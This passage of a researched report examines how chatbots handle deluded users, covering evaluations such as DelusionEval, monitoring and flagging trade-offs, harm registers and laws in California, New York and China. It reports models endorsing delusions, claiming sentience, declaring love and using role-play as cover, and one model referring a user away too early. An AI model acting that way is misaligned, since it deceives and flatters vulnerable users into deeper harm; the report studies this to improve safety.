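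A user may feel betrayed when a chatbot becomes firm after weeks of agreement. GPT-5.2 tried to prevent this by apologising for its earlier replies and saying it should have redirected the user sooner. That is honest, but a deluded person can fit an apology into the delusion, as Eugene Torres did. Nicholls and colleagues also note that recasting a shared belief as a metaphor could feel like gaslighting.

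The results come from one role-played conversation, usually with one reply per prompt, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-5 itself wrote the chatbot's half of the conversation in September 2025, including claims of emerging consciousness.

### Role-play

Many people use companion chatbots to tell stories, and a model trained to play along may treat a delusion as fiction. Grok 4.1 did this repeatedly. It denied having emotions when asked whether it returned the user's love, but replied "I choose you back" when the researchers gave it a name and referred to shared discoveries. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never checked whether this was true.

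Moore and colleagues found the same excuse in the reasoning of Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese model, which often justified its replies as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. In one case it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story the user's love had made it "alive", a distinction that someone who believes the story will not notice.

A chatbot could step out of the story and ask whether the user believes it. Neither study tested this, and frequent checks would annoy people who know they are writing fiction. A sensible compromise would be to check only when the story involves the user's real life, such as his neighbours or his medication. This would be harder for a companion app that presents its character as a real partner, because the product depends on staying in the story.

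### When to refer someone to other people

The test by Sterna and colleagues comes closest to the man's situation. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from a stressed, isolated and sleepless user who increasingly suspected surveillance. Four psychology students judged when each model began to treat his experiences as a possible mental health problem. The researchers also counted the days on which it advised him to use chatbots less or stop talking to it:

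| Model | First day it raised a possible mental health problem | Days it advised less chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | 0 |

On the third day, the user had only slept badly and worried that his devices were watching him. Sterna and colleagues think Claude Haiku 4.5 was too quick to treat this as illness and tell him to step away. Unusual experiences often pass, and reassurance might have helped him more at that stage. An early referral could also teach him that honesty ends the conversation, so he says less next time.

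The two GPT-5.1 models had the opposite fault. They eventually recognised the problem consistently, but they kept acting as his helper and never suggested a break from the chatbot, even though it had become part of what he was suspicious about. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to the careful reply, combining emotional support with frequent advice to step back. However, the raters agreed poorly about emotional support, and each model had only one conversation.

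A good referral can do more than provide a phone number. When Lee asked for help writing to his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 declined and instead drafted a letter that described frightening thoughts and asked for their support, without presenting the simulation as fact. This helps someone who finds it hard to ask for help, although a person convinced of the simulation might never send the letter. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that chatbots should quickly connect users to human support at signs of a crisis, and should explain why a safeguard was triggered. An explanation might make a sudden change of tone feel less like rejection.

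### Whether newer models do better

*DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, offers the broadest comparison. Moore and colleagues selected 677 conversation histories, 589 of them unique, from the transcripts of 18 people. Each history contained up to 20 messages and clearly showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. For each message from the user, the tested model saw the real conversation up to that point and wrote a new reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed the behaviour. The table gives the percentage of replies that did:

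| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
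| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

The original chatbots' scores are a misleading baseline because the researchers chose these histories for the bad behaviour they contained. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when it answered again. Some of that drop comes from the selection, and some may come from the retest lacking the original system instructions and memory. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the retested GPT-4o is fairer, and still shows a very large improvement. Refusals do not explain the generally low scores, since they made up only 5.4% of all replies.

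Progress is uneven across companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but expressed romantic interest just as often. Claude Opus 4.7 was no better than the older and smaller Haiku 4.5 on these measures. Grok 4.20 did worse than GPT-4o on three of the four. Extra reasoning before replying made little difference to GPT-5.4. The small Qwen3.5-9B endorsed delusions in only 9.0% of replies but discouraged self-harm in 5.7%, so a model that rarely endorses delusions can still fail to protect users.

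These results broadly support what OpenAI and Anthropic say about their models. OpenAI reported that its updates after GPT-5 handled mental health and emotional reliance better, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did well in outside tests. But in Sterna and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 never advised taking a break. In its technical report on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that the model encouraged delusions much less than earlier models did. This is consistent with the same test, in which the three Claude 4.5 models recognised the problem within six days, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

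These results may not apply to dedicated companion apps, because none of the tests included Replika or Character.AI. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, but this doesn't change how a character answers an adult who thinks his neighbours are spying on him.

The newest models are also largely untested on long delusional conversations. The *FIGS* test included GPT-6 Astra, but only in short conversations. *DelusionEval* included nothing newer than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20.

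### What simulated users and automated graders miss

Tests through an API may not show how a chatbot behaves in the product people use. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API, but the difference was smaller. OpenAI also moves some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model, which outside researchers cannot test at scale.

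A simulated user can behave in ways no person would. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the user finally agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while still typing. GPT-5 responded encouragingly throughout. A test that counted this as a successful referral would measure how compliant the simulated user was.

The simulated user's personality also affects how well a chatbot scores. SpiralBench, which the researcher Sam Paech developed, simulates 30 conversations with an impressionable user. When it launched in 2025, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored more than 86 points and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder. But *AI Induced Psychosis* (Hua, 2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on SpiralBench and quite well with a different set of simulated users. A ranking based on one kind of user may therefore not hold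 for others, such as people who are grieving or frightened.

*DelusionEval* avoids this problem by using real people's messages, but those messages are fixed. If GPT-5.4 writes a better reply, the user's next message still responds to the original reply. The test can't show whether the better reply would have calmed the user, driven them to another chatbot, or made no difference.

Automated graders also introduce errors. GPT-5.1, the judge in *DelusionEval*, agreed only moderately with human raters in earlier checks (a kappa of 0.51). Sterna and colleagues also used a program that measured how similar in meaning each reply was to the user's message. The program is largely insensitive to negation, so a reply affirming that the neighbours are watching could score about the same as one denying it.

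A grader's verdict depends on its criteria, even if it applies them perfectly. Reese and colleagues would mark the careful reply to the man as unsafe because it asks about his belief and keeps him talking. Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for sending the user away before anyone had helped him test his belief against reality. Training a chatbot to meet one of these standards could make it fail the other.

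## Monitoring, reporting and legal duties

A chatbot can respond more carefully to a deluded user, or involve someone else, only if a program or a person detects that something may be wrong. Some signs appear in a single message, but others become clear only over a long conversation or months of use.

### What a program could look for

The simplest way to monitor chats is to scan each message for danger, such as a plan to kill someone. Moore and colleagues checked Gemini's labels on donated chat logs by hand. The labels were correct for 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicide or self-harm (85%), but only 82 of 133 flagged for violence (62%). These figures don't measure how many dangerous messages Gemini missed. Scanning is hard because people use many euphemisms for suicide, and role-play can look like a real threat.

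A delusion is harder to recognise from one message, because "my neighbours go quiet whenever I do" could be an ordinary complaint. Over a whole conversation, a program could track how often the chatbot endorses an implausible belief, claims to be sentient or declares love. Moore and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of romantic messages or claims of sentience. Repeated requests by the user for a reality check might be another sign, since Allan Brooks made more than fifty. Most of these signals are in the chatbot's messages, so a company could act on them without deciding whether the user is ill. If a chatbot has told a user ten times, outside of fiction, that he is being followed, the company should correct the chatbot whatever his state of mind.

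Other changes take weeks or months to appear. A user may start writing at four in the morning instead of the afternoon, return to one subject every day, or stop mentioning friends. Comparing these habits with the user's own past makes sense, because a nurse on night shifts would otherwise always look sleepless. But the company would have to record users' habits for months, which is much more intrusive than checking one message.

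### Who could act on a warning

The model can act first, because it already has the conversation and no person needs to read it. It can stop endorsing the belief and ask how the user has been sleeping. If the conversation has made the model more likely to agree, a separate program should check it instead.

A human reviewer can use more judgement. Many of Moore and colleagues' participants had repeated crises while messaging, which suggests that giving people a hotline number is not always enough. They propose that crisis responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation. This might reach someone who would never call a hotline. However, if a user already believes that strangers are reading his messages, a responder joining the chat would confirm that belief.

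A clinician could act on slower changes if the patient agreed. For example, a man with bipolar disorder might let his psychiatrist see when he used a chatbot but not what he wrote. The psychiatrist would know his history and could phone him if he seemed to have stopped sleeping.

A user could also, while well, name a relative or friend for the company to contact and decide in advance what it may tell them. Some patients already make similar plans with their families in case they relapse. But the contact may become part of the delusion. Stein-Erik Soelberg allegedly came to believe that his mother was plotting against him. If he had found out about a warning sent to her, it might have seemed to confirm that belief. A company would therefore need to let users name more than one person.

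### Why most flagged users would be well

Researchers do not yet know which signals predict illness. UCSF (2026) announced in January that its psychiatrists and Stanford University researchers would compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Karthik Sarma, one of the researchers, hopes to find markers of an acute crisis that companies could use to restrict access to a chatbot or alert a child's parents. The study was due to start later in 2026, and no results appear to have been published.

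Medical records would add diagnoses and treatment dates, which the donated logs lacked. But a marker that works well among psychiatric patients may work badly among all chatbot users, because so few of them are ill. Suppose that 0.07% of users are affected, which is OpenAI's estimate for signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, the results would be:

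affected users flagged = 1,000,000 × 0.0007 × 0.90 = 630

unaffected users flagged = 1,000,000 × 0.9993 × 0.01 = 9,993

share of flagged users who are affected = 630 ÷ (630 + 9,993) ≈ 6%

About 94 of every 100 flagged users would be unaffected, because unaffected users outnumber affected ones by more than 1,400 to one. Catching all 700 affected users would raise the share of correct flags only to 6.5%. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,600 unaffected users.

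A second detector could help by checking only the users flagged by the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, 85% of the people flagged by both would be affected, but the two together would miss 19% of affected users instead of 10%. In practice their errors would probably overlap, since a novelist writing about surveillance could trigger both.

The same detector would be far more useful in a clinic. Suppose 1,000 patients agree to monitoring and 200 of them are relapsing. The detector would flag 180 of those 200 and 8 of the other 800, so about 96% of its warnings would be correct. The real figure might be lower, because patients who are well may still talk about their old delusions. Still, this is a good reason to try monitoring first with patients who have asked for it.

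### What a flag would justify

The right response depends largely on how much it would burden the 94 in 100 people who are not affected. A gentler reply, like the careful one to the man who thought his neighbours were monitoring him, burdens them little as long as the chatbot still answers their questions. The company could also offer a conversation with a trained person, as long as the user could decline.

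A flag like this would not justify calling the police. With 800 million weekly users, the detector would flag about 8.5 million people a week, roughly 8 million of them wrongly. A police visit can also be dangerous for someone who is ill. In a December letter to AI companies, 42 US attorneys general (2025) listed deaths in which reports had implicated chatbots, including that of a 35-year-old Florida man in an encounter with police.

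Having people review every flag first would be impractical. At five minutes each, 8.5 million flags a week would require nearly 18,000 full-time reviewers. A company would have to reserve human review for the most serious messages.

If a user says whom he intends to kill and when, the threat is reason enough to consider calling the police, whether or not he is deluded. A human should read the conversation first, because more than a third of the messages that Gemini labelled as violent were false alarms.

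### Privacy, honesty and dissent

People tell companion chatbots things they have told nobody else. A stored score for "possible psychosis", even a wrong one, could harm someone if an employer or insurer obtained it. The main reply to this privacy objection is that automatic checking need not expose the messages to anyone new, because the company already processes them to generate answers. The greater risks come from storing the results, sharing them and letting staff read the chats. Companies could delete scores quickly and ask for the user's consent before involving a clinician or relative.

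Companies can also find many faults without monitoring real users. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes SIM-VAIL, an automated test that researchers ran on nine chatbots. In 810 simulated conversations with users who had vulnerabilities such as depression or psychosis, they found that chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns. Such a test can help a company fix a chatbot before release, but it cannot identify a particular person who needs immediate help.

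Monitoring might also discourage people from being honest. Sarma says that patients sometimes worry about being judged if they tell a doctor what they discuss with AI. A person who fears being sent to hospital would have even more reason to say nothing, or to move to a chatbot that nobody monitors. Companies could reduce this fear by explaining in advance what a human might read and what would happen next, but an unknown number of people would still hold back. If flags became less common after a company announced its policy, the company could not easily tell whether its users were healthier or just more guarded.

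A system for detecting delusions could also be used against people with unpopular beliefs. A whistleblower and a man with a persecutory delusion may both say that powerful people are hiding the truth and watching them. There is precedent for such misuse in the Soviet Union, where psychiatrists diagnosed some political dissidents with schizophrenia and confined them to hospitals.

China's new rules combine protection from manipulation with political control. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the article that forbids chatbots from excessively catering to users also bans content that spreads rumours, conducts "illegal religious activities" or violates "socialist core values". A chatbot might break the ban on rumours by endorsing a false conspiracy theory, but also by repeating a true allegation against an official.

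Looking for signs such as lost sleep or evidence invented by the chatbot, rather than for particular beliefs, reduces the risk of mislabelling dissent. It does not remove that risk, because religious converts and political activists also stay up late and drop old friends. Moore and colleagues warn that their labels can fit ordinary conversations and should not be used to classify a chat log as delusional. The risk of mislabelling is another reason to keep the response to a flag mild, and to keep the results from governments unless there is a specific threat to someone's safety.

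### Reporting harm

Companies have chat logs but rarely know whether a user later went to hospital, and hospitals seldom have their patients' logs. A register of adverse events, meaning suspected harms, could combine the two sources. Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised data with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. They would include borderline cases, in which a pattern of use was worrying but nobody reported harm, since these might reveal early warning signs. They also want companies to publish the results of their safety experiments, favourable or not.

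Drug regulators already run registers of suspected side effects, where doctors and patients can report a reaction without proving that the drug caused it. These reports can reveal problems that clinical trials missed. A similar register for chatbots, like the Human Line Project's count, could not show how common the harm is. Companies could provide some of the missing context by publishing how many people used each model and for how long.

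A useful report would include the dates when symptoms and heavy use began, any sleep loss or drug use, and the exact version of the model. The version matters because GPT-5 behaved very differently in August and October 2025 under the same name. With the patient's consent, the report could also include the chat log. Removing the patient's name would not make the log anonymous, since months of conversation may describe their job, family and town.

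The attorneys general asked companies to publish a log of incidents and how they responded to each, along with summary statistics on complaints. They also asked companies to notify users who received potentially harmful replies. Such a notice might have helped Brooks, but Eugene Torres might have worked it into his delusion.

Clinicians can start by asking patients about their chatbot use. UCSF's psychiatrists recommend this, and encourage patients to raise the subject themselves. A psychiatrist might ask when and for how long patients use a chatbot, whether it feels like a friend, and what it has told them about their illness or medication. If it has advised them to stop taking a drug, their doctor needs to know. Asking every patient would also make hospital records more reliable. Patients are more likely to answer honestly if the questions sound as routine as those about sleep or alcohol.

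### What the law covers

As of December 2026, the main laws on companion chatbots deal with suicide, children and telling users that they are talking to a machine. None of the three laws in the table mentions delusions. The letter from the attorneys general does, but it is not a law.

| Measure | Users' delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Minors | Disclosure that the chatbot is a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
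| Attorneys general's letter, December 2025 | Describes them as a harm | Requests a policy on reporting cases to others | Requests safeguards suited to the child's age | Objects to chatbots posing as human |
| California's SB 243, signed October 2025 | Not mentioned | Requires a prevention protocol and crisis referrals | Requires break reminders and limits on sexual content | Required if a reasonable person would be misled, and for known minors |
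| New York's Article 47, in force November 2025 | Not mentioned | Requires detection and crisis referrals | No separate rules | Required at the start, up to once a day, and every three hours |
| China's interim measures, in force July 2026 | Not mentioned | Requires intervention and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Bans virtual partners and relatives | Required for all users |

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general wrote to companies including OpenAI, Google, Character Technologies and Replika. They complained that chatbots had encouraged users' delusions or assured users that they were not delusional. They requested 16 changes, including safety tests before release, independent audits, and recalls if a company could not stop dangerous outputs. They also asked companies to separate safety decisions from efforts to raise revenue.

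The attorneys general's letter refers to "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one that makes the chatbot seem human. A wrong date in a history answer would therefore count, even if the user is well. The attorneys general also ask companies to publish a policy on when they will report users to clinicians, police or parents, but only for illegal drug use, threats of violence and self-harm. The letter does not itself create legal duties, but the attorneys general warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing state laws, and asked them to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026.

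California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general assistant that people also use for company is probably covered. Operators must have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and must publish details of it. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

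From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. That number will be hard to interpret, because a company that fails to detect most crises will make few referrals. The law also leaves a large gap. If an adult knew that he was using a chatbot and had no thoughts of suicide, it would not require the chatbot to do anything about his belief that he had been chosen to save Europe.

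Californian legislators have since considered AB 1988, a bill that responds more directly to such cases. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) lists delusions among the harms that prompted the bill and describes a feedback loop that reinforces users' beliefs. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026), the April 2026 version would require a chatbot to pause and direct the user to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours. A delusion that developed calmly over several weeks might never trigger the pause.

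New York law requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring users to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). It also requires them to remind users, adults as well as children, that they are not communicating with a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). But many of the users in the donated logs believed that the chatbot was a conscious machine, and a reminder that it is not human would not contradict that belief.

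According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, twelve states passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, all of which require reminders that the user is talking to AI. Washington's law takes effect in January 2027. Since July 2026, Tennessee has also barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). That ban would apply to a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist, but apparently not to one that advised a patient to refuse medication without claiming to be a professional.

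The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, not on delusions. The companies' answers could still be relevant to adults if they show what the companies knew about the effects of very long conversations. The inquiry can inform later action, but it does not require companies to make their chatbots safer.

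**China.** The Chinese government proposed its rules in December 2025, and the final version took effect on 15 July 2026. The rules come closer than the American laws to regulating sycophancy, because they forbid chatbots from excessively catering to users in ways that create emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. Companies also may not make replacing social contact a goal of their service. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must not obstruct users who try to leave.

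If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must respond with calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If a user's life is in danger, the company must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. These duties might help someone in an agitated manic episode, but not necessarily someone who calmly explains that his neighbours are poisoning him. None of the 32 articles in City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation (2026) mentions delusions or psychosis.

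The rules cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and question-answering tools that do not provide it, so it is unclear how they apply to a general assistant that some people use as a companion. Fines are limited to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a large company, but regulators can order a company to stop providing a service.

The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the Chinese rules for defining vulnerability too simply. The rules give special protection to children and the elderly, and Dong and Wang would also consider users' mental condition. This could extend protection to people with psychosis, but companies would first have to find out which users were ill, which would cause false alarms and reduce users' privacy.
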